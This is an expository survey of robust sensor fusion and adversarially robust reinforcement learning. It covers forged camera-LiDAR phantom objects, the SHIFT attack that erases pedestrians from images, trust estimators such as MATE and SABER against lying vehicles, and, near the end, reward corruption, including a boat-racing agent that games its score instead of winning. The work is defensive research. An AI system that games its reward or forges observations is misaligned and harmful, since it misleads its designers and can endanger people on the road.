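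Prior knowledge can overturn a majority. If the car was travelling at 101 km/h a tenth of a second ago, it cannot be travelling at 400 km/h now, so the system should trust the one sensor that reports 100 over the others that report 400. Differences in reliability can also overturn a majority. Suppose one obstacle detector is wrong 0.1% of the time and two cheaper ones are each wrong 10% of the time, all independently. If the good detector reports a clear road and the other two report an obstacle, a simple vote would choose the obstacle, even though these readings are about 12 times as likely on a clear road as on a blocked one.

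Working sensors give slightly different readings, so a voter has to decide which readings count as agreeing. In interval fusion, which the computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed, each sensor reports a range that contains the true value if the sensor works. With n sensors and at most f faulty ones, the true value lies in at least n − f of the ranges, so the fused range runs from the lowest to the highest value that lies in that many. If three sensors report 98–102, 100–104 and 398–402 km/h and at most one is faulty, the fused range is 100–102 km/h.

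A faulty sensor can still make the result less precise. If the third range were 90–110 km/h, the fused range would widen to 98–104 km/h. With four sensors and one fault, the fused range cannot be wider than the widest range from a correct sensor. The method relies on each working sensor's range containing the true speed, so the fused range can miss that speed if a designer makes the sensor ranges too narrow.

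### Errors with a common cause

The bounds depend on how many sensors are false, regardless of the cause. In practice, designers choose f by estimating how likely several sensors are to fail at once, usually assuming that failures are independent. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%.

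If there is also a 0.1% chance of an event that makes every sensor wrong together, the figures become 0.13% and 0.10%, and adding more sensors cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The cause may be fog, a shared power supply, or the same software in every unit. A second radar running the faulty software from the Paccar trucks would have agreed with the first in wrongly reporting a vehicle in the lane.

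Partly shared errors also reduce the value of redundancy. If n sensors each have a noise variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors of a hundred equally accurate sensors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, averaging their readings gives a less precise estimate than averaging four such sensors with independent errors. A filter that assumed all hundred were independent would compute a variance about 26 times too small, which can make the filter diverge.

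Networks of vehicles create such correlations when they pass on estimates that already contain each other's data. Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026), in *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems*, simulated a vehicle that receives information from roadside sensors, and scored its object detection by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. The vehicle scored 0.60 alone. Fusion that treated every report as independent raised this to 0.86 when there were no correlations, but only to 0.74 with minor correlations and 0.62 with major ones, which is almost no improvement over the vehicle alone.

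A more cautious method scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86 in the same three conditions. One such method is covariance intersection, which combines estimates without claiming more precision than they support, whatever the correlation between them. For two estimates of a single distance, each with a variance of 1, it gives a variance of 1, while the rule that assumes independence gives 0.5. The cautious method also scored higher when there were no correlations, so the two methods probably differ in other ways too, and the simple method's steep fall is a clearer result than the gap between them.

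### Forged agreement

An adversary can deliberately create a common-mode failure by forging matching reports from two sensors. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each detect 99% of obstacles and have a false alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, two matching reports have a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801, which raises the 1% prior from the earlier braking example to 99%. With a 0.1% chance that someone has forged both, the ratio falls to about 891 and the posterior to 90%. The cap that applied to repeated reports from one sensor also applies to agreement between different sensors, and here it depends on how hard it is to forge both at once.

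Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested false objects that appeared at the same place in both the camera image and the LiDAR data. They used 400 recorded street scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and added a false car to 200 of them and a false pedestrian to the other 200, at 20 to 40 metres from the vehicle. They counted an attack as successful if the perception model detected the right kind of object at the intended place with confidence above 0.5.

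This happened in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars, with an average confidence of 0.75 in the successful attacks, and 83% for pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56. Khan and Hasan edited the data directly and carried out no physical attack, so their results assume that both forgeries reach the sensors perfectly. On a road, an attacker would have to keep the forgeries aligned in space and synchronized to within tens of milliseconds while the target vehicle moves.

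The experiment also doesn't measure how much the agreement between the sensors contributed, because it included no trial in which only one sensor's data was forged. The model used PointPillars, a detection network designed for LiDAR data, so the false laser points alone might have produced many of the detections. Khan and Hasan copied the false objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a detector that rejected them would probably reject many real objects too. The result is good evidence that a fusion model accepts a convincing forgery once it is in the data, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could put one there.

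### Whether fusion models notice a bad sensor

Most modern driving systems combine sensor data with a neural network rather than by voting. The network turns each sensor's data into numerical features and combines them, and training determines how much each sensor contributes. The network may therefore still give a lot of weight to a sensor that was useful in the training data but has since become unreliable.

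Suppose a system combines distance estimates from a camera that is typically 1 m off and a radar that is typically 2 m off. If their errors are independent, the best fixed weights are 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar. If the camera then develops an error of 10 m, the combined estimate will be about 8 m off, much worse than the radar alone. A network can in principle learn to change the weights when a sensor's data look wrong, but only if training favors doing so.

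*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models. Two detect objects and three estimate depth, the distance to each point in the image. The tests used the public nuScenes driving dataset, with eight kinds of simulated disturbance to the camera and three to the radar, applied to only one sensor at a time. The camera disturbances blurred or distorted the image, while the radar disturbances made distances wrong, added false points or removed real ones.

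The table compares the strongest vertical motion blur with radar distance errors of 200%. Each figure is the change from the same model's result on clean data. A lower detection score or a higher depth error is worse.

| Model | Measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +116% to +175% | +21% |
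| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | Depth error | +333% | +17% |

Zhou and colleagues list two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, which is why its result is given as a range. Even the mildest blur setting, which was much weaker, raised the depth error of Cam&mmWave by 251%, although the other depth models were less affected.

The radar data were intact during the camera tests, so a model that detected the blur could have used them more. The large losses suggest that the models mostly kept relying on the camera. Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that the models depend mainly on the image because camera images are dense and radar data sparse. The models also filter radar points and weight them by confidence, and the detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match. As a result, false radar points have little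 influence, as do true ones that contradict the camera.

They did not test this explanation separately, but one of their results supports it. Removing 70% of the radar points worsened each model's main score by only about 2% to 4%. If a model loses so little without most of the radar data, its resistance to false radar data is weak evidence that it can detect false data. However, the remaining points may have been enough for the models to perform well, and there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a wrong radar distance. The five models clearly depend on the camera, but the tests do not prove that radar is the safer sensor.

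Zhou and colleagues suggest continuously estimating how reliable the camera and the radar are, and shifting weight away from the worse one. When the two disagree, the system could compare each with a prediction from earlier frames. This uses the prior as a third source of evidence, but a slow attack may already have corrupted the earlier frames. They present the approach as a direction for research and have not tested it.

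### Estimating trust during use

Trust estimators try to learn how reliable each source is while the system is running. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents one for vehicles and roadside units that send their observations to a central computer. MATE rates each vehicle or unit as a whole, so it does not distinguish a bad camera from a bad radar in the same car. It also requires a trustworthy central computer.

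MATE keeps two running totals for each source, α for supporting evidence and β for contrary evidence, and estimates trust in the source as α / (α + β). It works in four steps.

1. Predict. The software works out from each source's LiDAR data which areas that source can see, so that a car loses no trust for missing an object behind a truck.
2. Compare. It matches the source's reported objects with a shared list. Reporting a well-supported object raises trust. Reporting a doubtful object, or missing a well-supported one in plain view, lowers it.
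3. Update. It adds the new evidence to α and β, and can multiply contrary evidence so that a source loses trust faster than it gains it. Old evidence gradually fades.
4. Weight. It reduces the Kalman gain for the source's reports according to its trust.

For example, a source with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.8. It reports an object with a trust of only 0.1, and the evidence has a weight of 0.9. This adds 0.09 to α and 0.81 to β, so the source's trust falls to 0.74. If contrary evidence counts four times as much, trust falls to 0.61 instead, and the simplest weighting reduces a Kalman gain of 0.8 to 0.49.

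Hallyburton and Pajic tested this in simulated street junctions with four sources. When one source reported nonexistent objects, MATE removed 94% of the extra error that the attack caused. When two did, it removed 76%. The rule that false sources must be a minority covers attackers who coordinate, so the second result doesn't break it. Here the nonexistent objects moved at random, so the two attackers' false reports were unlikely to support each other. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to detect, unless the sources that contradict them are already highly trusted.

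A later test found that MATE was weak against some much smaller attacks. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared MATE with their own estimator, SABER, on simulated traffic scenes with three to five vehicles. One vehicle behaved normally for ten frames and then hid a real object or invented a false one for ten more. When the vehicles shared lists of detected objects, MATE flagged 97% of the attackers that hid one object, but only 11% of those that invented one. It also flagged 22% to 23% of vehicles before any attack began.

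One reason is that MATE pools the evidence about all objects. If a vehicle correctly reports 20 objects and invents one in every frame, the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it by 20 to 1, so its trust settles near 95% however long the attack lasts. Counting the evidence against it four times lowers its trust only to 83%, and also penalises honest vehicles more for their mistakes. When Liu and colleagues made MATE's penalty four times as large, MATE caught 36% of the attackers that invented objects, but the share of honest vehicles flagged by the end of the attack rose from 10% to 32%.

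The other reason is that the trust estimates can be circular. An invented object has no history, and the attacker's own reports raise the estimated trust in that object, which then makes the attacker look more reliable. SABER leaves out a vehicle's own reports when it estimates how far to trust that vehicle. It also keeps a separate trust score for each vehicle's reports about each suspicious object. The lowest of these scores limits the vehicle's overall trust, so many true reports about other cars cannot make up for persistent false reports about one object.

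SABER flagged 90% of the attackers that hid one object and all of those that invented one, along with 3% to 6% of honest vehicles. Its designers ran these tests themselves, and the detection rates depend on the thresholds they chose for each method. But a comparison across all thresholds supports the main finding. Given a random attacker that invents one object and a random honest vehicle, SABER gave the attacker the lower trust score 96% of the time, compared with 53% for MATE and 50% expected by chance.

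SABER needs repeated contradictions about the same object, so it can miss attacks that last only a frame or two or that keep switching between objects. It also needs other vehicles that can see the disputed place. If only one can, and its record is about as good as the attacker's, the estimator has no way to decide between their conflicting reports, and the car still has to brake or drive on.

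## Choosing actions that hold up if the observation is false

When two sources disagree and nothing shows which one is false, a system can still look for an action that works acceptably either way. For example, a car that slows down loses a little time if the road is clear and avoids a serious crash if it is blocked. To find such an action, the system needs a list of the situations that could have produced its observation and an estimate of how each action would turn out in each of them.

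Researchers have developed this idea mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action or a probability for each possible action. The value of a state is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99.

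### An adversary who changes only the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

1. The world is in a true state s.
2. The adversary picks a state from a set B(s) and shows it to the policy.
3. The policy chooses an action for the state it sees.
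4. The world changes and pays a reward according to the true state and the action.

The adversary can only show the policy an observation from the set B(s), where s is the true state. This set might contain every position within 2 m of the true one. The adversary doesn't change the world itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with an older kind of robust reinforcement learning, in which the policy sees the true state but the world may behave differently than in training, for instance because a robot's limb is heavier.

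Zhang and colleagues use an example with three states, which can be pictured as three rooms in a ring. At each step the agent stays or moves to the next room. It earns one point for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3. Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave room 1 and stay in room 2 or 3. This earns a point at every step, which gives a value of 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

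Suppose the adversary can now make any room look like any other. It shows room 2 whenever the agent is in room 1, so the agent stays, and shows room 1 whenever the agent is in room 2 or 3, so the agent leaves. The agent never earns a point. The table gives the values of four policies under the worst attack.

| Policy | Starting in room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
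| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 34 | 33 | 33 |

The random policy does better than the normally perfect one because it ignores the observation, so the adversary has nothing to exploit. In an ordinary decision process, some policy without randomness is always at least as good as any random one, and a single policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that both facts can fail when an adversary controls the observation. To score 100 from rooms 2 and 3, a policy that looks only at the current observation must always stay in them. The adversary can show it room 1 while it is in either room, so it must also stay whenever it sees room 1, and it therefore scores nothing from room 1.

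They leave policies with memory to later work, but their example shows why memory could help. Suppose the agent also sees its own reward, which the adversary can't forge. The agent stays for one step and, if it earns a point, keeps staying. Otherwise it must be in room 1, so it moves once and then stays. Its values are 99, 100 and 100, almost the best possible from every room. This works only if the reward is genuine, because the agent relies on it in place of the corrupted observation.

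### Training a policy to react less

Zhang and colleagues also limit the damage that the adversary can do to a given policy:

lost value ≤ α × D

D measures how much the adversary can change the policy's behaviour. It is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities in any state s and those in a false state from B(s). If D is 0.1, no false observation can change the probability of any action by more than ten percentage points. The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, R_max.

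*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the original constant to 2R_max / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this raises α only slightly, from 19,802 to 20,000. The constant's size matters much more, because an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.5%. The constant is so large because one wrong action may spoil the hundred or so later steps that still count, and the adversary can try to cause one at every step.

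As a guarantee, then, the bound is nearly useless for long tasks. It does suggest how to train a policy, because a smaller D means a smaller possible loss. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

training loss = usual loss + weight × largest change in behaviour over B(s)

For a robot that chooses how hard to drive each joint, the change is the distance between the movement it would make in the true state and the one it would make in the false state. For a game with a few buttons, the penalty applies when some false state would make a different button look best, or nearly so. Searching every false state in B(s) takes too long, so training either looks for a bad one by following the network's gradients or calculates an upper limit on the change.

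The penalty was tested on simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward in each case for robots trained with the gradient search. The random noise and the attacks stay within the same limits.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Random noise | Strongest attack | With penalty, no attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
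| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The ordinary Walker2d policy lost 3% of its reward to random noise and 80% to the strongest attack, so a test with noise alone would have made it look safe. The penalty helped against every attack, though the Hopper policy still lost more than half its reward. The alternative, training on attacked observations, failed badly. A Hopper policy trained with attacks on half its steps got a reward of only 174 even when it was not attacked afterward.

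Making a policy robust can lower its normal performance, although the Humanoid result suggests that it can also leave normal performance unchanged or even improve it. In the video game Freeway, an ordinary policy scored 34 without an attack and 0 when the adversary could change each pixel's brightness by one part in 255. One version of the penalty raised the score under attack to 30 but also lowered the score without an attack to 30.

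The penalty also treats every difference within B(s) as unimportant. A car should act differently when a pedestrian is in the road than when the pedestrian is on the kerb, but if the two observations differ by less than the adversary's limit, the penalty pushes the car towards acting the same in both cases. The random policy in the three rooms is the extreme case. Its D is zero, and it earns half of what was available. Designers usually choose the penalty's weight by trial and error. Andam and colleagues propose adjusting it during training instead, raising it while the policy falls short of a robustness requirement and lowering it once the policy meets the requirement.

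### Taking the action with the best worst case

A designer can also leave the trained policy as it is and add caution at the moment of decision. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present such a method, called CARRL. It works with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of every action in a given state. An ordinary policy takes the action with the highest estimate for the observed state. CARRL adds three steps:

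1. Take all the states within a chosen distance ε of the reading.
2. For each action, find the lowest estimate over those states.
3. Take the action whose lowest estimate is highest.

Suppose that three states could lie behind a reading and the network gives these estimates.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

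If the reading matches state 1, an ordinary policy takes A, but CARRL takes B because B's worst-case score is 3 and A's is −20. Compared with A, B gives up 6 points in the first two states and gains 23 in the third.

CARRL doesn't account for how likely the third state is. If that state has probability p, A's expected reward is 10 − 30p and B's is 4 − p, so B is better on average only when p is above about 21%. If state 3 normally occurs 1% of the time, p reaches that level only if the reading is about 26 times as probable in state 3 as in the other two. An adversary might achieve that by sending this reading whenever state 3 occurs. Ordinary noise seldom would, so against noise CARRL would give up almost 6 points per decision for protection that is rarely needed.

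With continuous readings there are infinitely many states to check, and finding a neural network's exact minimum output over a region takes too long for a moving robot. CARRL instead calculates a lower bound on that minimum by passing the whole range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Most units in the network output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's possible inputs are all positive or all negative, the calculation for that unit is exact. If they include both, CARRL encloses the unit's output between two straight lines. In the collision tests described below, calculating the bound raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds.

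The limit can be too pessimistic, especially for a large region. In one example, the lowest estimate Everett and colleagues found by sampling was 0.3, while the calculated limit was 0.16. A tighter but slower calculation led to the same action more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1, so the excess pessimism matters mainly at higher values of ε.

The method also returns a certificate, an upper limit on how much reward the chosen action could give up. This is the highest estimate for any action in any listed state, minus the lowest estimate for the chosen action. In the table it is 10 − 3 = 7, and the real loss from choosing B is at most 6. The certificate holds only if the true state is on the list and the network's estimates are right. Because those estimates come from training with accurate observations, the certificate covers a false reading now but not further false readings later.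 Everett and colleagues list an adversary who plans several steps ahead as an open problem.

### How much caution helped in tests

In the video game Pong, Everett and colleagues had an adversary shift the ball's image down by up to seven pixels, so that an ordinary policy placed its paddle too low and missed. Their defence, CARRL, considered every ball position from the observed one up to ε pixels higher. Its score rose as ε approached the size of the adversary's shift and fell when ε exceeded it. The test favoured CARRL, because it was set up for an adversary that could only move the ball down. A real defender would have to guess the kind of forgery as well as its size.

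In the second test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting another agent, while an adversary or random noise falsified its observations of the other agent's position. Higher values of ε led to fewer collisions. The reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 m and dropped sharply above about 0.2 m. At 2 m the agent stayed away from its goal, as described earlier, even though its observations in that run were accurate.

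The reward in this test was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for doing neither. An agent that maximised the average reward would keep heading for the goal unless a collision was more than 80% likely. An agent that follows a worst-case rule gives up the goal as soon as every route to it includes a possible collision, because 0 is better than −0.25. It can therefore follow the rule correctly and never reach the goal.

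The rule was only part of the cause. Everett and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the network, because very cautious moves took the agent into situations unlike those in its training, where the network's estimates were poor. The calculated limits also become looser as ε grows. Everett told MIT AeroAstro that the point of failure is useful because it gives researchers an upper limit when they tune the method.

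Against an adversary, the best ε was close to the largest shift the adversary could make, because an adversary can always make that shift. It was smaller than the largest possible error when the source was random noise, which rarely reaches its extreme. For normally distributed noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers 95% of errors. In a system that takes thirty readings a second, errors would still exceed ε often, about three times every two seconds.

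### Using history to shorten the list

A worst-case rule becomes less cautious if the system can use earlier observations to rule out some of the possible states. With each new reading, the system works out which states the world could have reached from the previously possible ones, and keeps only those that could have led to the new reading.

Suppose a sensor's distance readings are wrong by at most 2 m, and the true distance changes by at most 1 m between readings. A reading of 10 m means the true distance is between 8 and 12 m, so by the next reading it must be between 7 and 13 m. If the next reading is 13 m, which by itself would mean 11 to 15 m, the two together leave only 11 to 13 m. This range is half as wide as the range from either reading alone, so the system can safely choose bolder actions. In the table of actions A and B, ruling out state 3 changes the worst cases to 10 for A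 and 4 for B, so the same cautious rule now picks A.

Comparing a reading with earlier ones can also reveal a false assumption. If the third reading is 17 m, the sensor's limits imply a distance of 15 to 19 m, but the earlier readings allow only 10 to 14 m. No distance fits both ranges, so at least one of the designer's two limits must be wrong.

Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning uses past observations to form a belief about the true state, then chooses the action that does best in the worst case. With camera images there are too many possible states to list, so some defences use a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such defences, DMBP and DP-DQN, which reconstruct the true state or form a belief about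 it, and says they withstand the strongest earlier attacks.

All of these methods lose their protection if they rule out the true state. If an earlier reading was off by 3 m when the designer allowed for only 2 m, the system may wrongly rule out state 3, take action A and score −20. A method that ignored earlier readings would have kept state 3 as a possibility and chosen B.

### Guaranteed minimum rewards

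CARRL's certificate covers one decision, but a designer would rather know how badly a whole task can go. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified individual actions. They proved that no permitted attack could change any of their policy's actions in the game Pong, but they could prove this for only 48% of actions in RoadRunner. They thought it was impossible to guarantee a total reward for most tasks, because the rewards depend on how the world responds.

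Later methods avoid this problem by changing the policy so that it adds random noise to every observation before choosing an action. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's shift, the shifted observations are statistically almost the same as the unshifted ones, so the policy's behaviour can't change much, whatever network it uses.

For example, suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a policy completes its task 90% of the time with that noise. If the adversary's shifts have a total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 0.5, the policy will succeed at least 78% of the time. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that total allows a shift of only 0.05 per step, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. A longer task or a stronger adversary therefore requires more noise, which makes the policy worse when nobody is attacking.

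Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these guarantees to designers who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. Their measure is roughly

score = mean reward + (β/2) × variance of reward

where β is negative for a designer who dislikes risk. With β = −0.1, a policy with a mean of 10 and a variance of 40 scores about 8, while a policy with a mean of 9 and a variance of 4 scores about 8.8.

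They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and compared the reward each could guarantee. Policies with some risk aversion generally had higher guarantees than those with none, particularly against stronger attacks. The guarantee fell again with further risk aversion because the policies became too conservative, even when the score itself penalised risk. CARRL showed the same pattern as ε grew, so excessive caution lowers the guaranteed reward as well as the average.

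### Forgeries that leave the true state off the list

Attacks on images are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel. Sun and colleagues argue that many defences look strong only because such attacks can barely change what an image shows. In their driving example, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 out of 255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were.

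Their own attack, SHIFT, replaces the image with a different but realistic one. They train a diffusion model on images from the normal environment to generate a plausible next frame from the previous ones. During the attack, they steer the model towards frames that will make the policy choose a harmful action, and use a second network to keep the frames realistic. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The other shows an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

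CARRL can't help when a forgery erases a pedestrian, because it checks only images close to the one it received. None of those images contains a pedestrian, so the car drives on. A designer could make CARRL also check images with a pedestrian anywhere in the picture, but then the car would behave like the agent that never reached its goal. Comparing the image with earlier frames doesn't help much either, because the attacker makes each false frame follow naturally from the one before.

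Sun and colleagues report that their SHIFT attack defeated all known defences and cut the total reward by more than half in various environments. But their attacker knows the policy and its defences, has a clean copy of the environment to train on, sees the true state at every moment and can replace the whole image. On a real car, an attacker would probably need to control the link between the camera and the computer to do this. Securing that link or adding an independent sensor would protect the car better than any adjustment to the policy.

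### Robot policies that follow instructions

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of these models also receive measurements of the robot's own position, known as proprioception. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested how seven of them cope with faults in 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths and with five random seeds. Including undisturbed runs for comparison, there were 93,800 attempts.

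The models completed 79% to 97% of the tasks without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. The undisturbed score was a poor guide to robustness. AVA-VLA went from 95% of tasks completed without disturbances to 50% with them, while CogACT went from 94% to 58%. The table shows five of the most damaging disturbances and how much of its normal success rate a model kept under each.

| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Worst model | Best model |
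|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the view blocked | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors in the measured position of the robot's hand | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Delayed movements | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

A blocked view and a wrong hand position hurt every model, whereas blur and distracting text ruined some models' performance but affected others much less. With even the mildest distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2% of their normal success, while the other five kept at least 60%, so models can clearly handle the same input better. Such a large gap on the same task suggests that the weakness comes from how the designers trained the models or formatted their instructions.

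Losing proprioception divided the models in a similar way. At the strongest setting, three of them kept 7% or less of their normal success, and the other four did about as well as at milder settings. Those four may have learned to get enough information about the arm from the camera, which would give them a usable second source that the other three lack. Chen and colleagues would need to test each model with different inputs removed to confirm this.

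These disturbances imitate faults rather than attacks designed for a particular model, so the results probably understate what an adversary could do. The benchmark also counts only completed tasks, so an arm that stops safely when something covers its camera scores the same as one that carries on and knocks everything over. A model could therefore become safer without improving its score, or gain points by carrying on when it should stop.

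### Repairing the image before the policy sees it

Retraining a large robot model is expensive, so some researchers try to repair its inputs instead. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) place a second neural network between the camera and the policy to estimate the clean image from the damaged one.

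The network learned to restore images from 48,660 pairs of damaged and clean frames. The clean frames came from recordings of one successful run of each task in two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and Meta-World, and the damaged frames were copies with artificial faults added. Training rewards the network for matching the original pixels, preserving the structure of the image, and producing restored images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

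They tested two robot models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successful attempts without and then with restoration.

| Camera fault | π0.5 on LIBERO | SmolVLA on LIBERO | SmolVLA on Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
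| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

In the best result, heavy black lines reduced π0.5's score from 90% to 2%, and restoration brought it back to 87%. But restoration made π0.5 worse under random noise, which the model had handled well unaided. On LIBERO, restoration also made SmolVLA worse in three of the six conditions, including when the camera was working properly.

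Whether to restore every image therefore depends on how often the camera fails. If heavy black lines are the only fault, restoration raises π0.5's average success once they affect more than about 1% of attempts. For SmolVLA on Meta-World, the threshold is about 49%, because restoration lowers success by 11 points when the camera works. A reliable detector that switched restoration on only for damaged images would avoid most of that loss.

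The restoring network acts as a learned prior. Where the camera provides no information, the network fills the gap with whatever the training images make likely. It could fill a black square this way in these experiments because the test tasks and the kinds of fault were the same as in training. The high success rates show that this works when the hidden part of the scene is typical, but they give little evidence about what happens when the square hides something unexpected, such as a person's hand.

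In the braking example from the start, a 1% chance of an obstacle was enough to make a car without a sensor stop. Suppose instead that the car has a camera, dirt covers it, and a network restores the image. The most likely picture is a clear road, so the network produces one, and the policy treats it as a real observation. The car drives on, even in the 1% of cases when there is an obstacle. The network has turned a lack of information into apparent evidence that the road is clear, which is the effect the SHIFT attacker achieved by erasing pedestrians.

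Training the network to make its images look real increases this risk, because the policy then can't distinguish invented regions from observed ones. The network can also remove real objects from the visible part of the scene. For example, it might erase a thin black cable, because the black lines added in its training pairs were always faults.

A safer design would also give the policy a record of which parts of the image the network had filled in. The policy could keep working from the restored image, but a worst-case check would treat those parts as unknown and slow the robot before it reached into the areas they cover. To test this design, researchers would need to place unfamiliar objects where the damaged part of the image would hide them, and count collisions as well as completed tasks.

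## Rewards and human orders as fallible evidence

A learning system also receives observations about what it should achieve, such as rewards from a program or supervisor, or orders from a user, and these can be wrong too. In the three-room example, an agent that saw a false position could recover by checking whether it had earned a point, but only because the adversary could not forge the reward.

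A false reward does damage that a false sensor reading usually does not, because a learner searches for high rewards. If the reward is wrongly high in one place, the learner will tend to find it and stay there.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) call this the reward corruption problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. (Tom Everitt is not the Michael Everett who developed CARRL.) In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored about 20% more than winning, and it lost every race. In another, hypothetical example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

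They model such cases as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and rules for how actions change the state, but the reward has three parts:

- the true reward, which measures what the designer wants in each state
- the corruption function, which can alter the reward differently in each state
- the observed reward, which is what the learner receives

observed reward in state s = C<sub>s</sub>(true reward in state s)

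For the house robot, C changes every reward in the shower to 1 and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than an optimal policy that knows the real situation. In their no-free-lunch theorem, they prove that if nothing limits how the observed reward may differ from the true one, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could suffer.

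The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. A learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it therefore collects 10 in the other.

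Limiting the corruption to a few states does not solve the problem. Suppose a robot can stay in any of four rooms, and at most two of them give false rewards.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if the hall and shower are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

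Both explanations fit the observed rewards exactly, so the robot can't tell which is right by making more visits, just as taking more readings couldn't reveal a sensor's constant offset. A robot that maximises its observed reward stays in the shower. If the hall and shower are corrupt, it gets 0.25 per step when it could have had 1.

A more careful robot would treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. But if these are the only two explanations, it still chooses the shower whenever its prior for the explanation involving corruption is below a third. The kitchen looks like a safe compromise only because the table leaves out other pairs of rooms that might be corrupt, some of which include the kitchen.

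Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even when many states are good and the learner can reach and stay in any of them, both kinds of learner can lose 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With four rooms this is 0.75, as in the table. Using the reward as evidence therefore doesn't protect a learner that has nothing to check it against.

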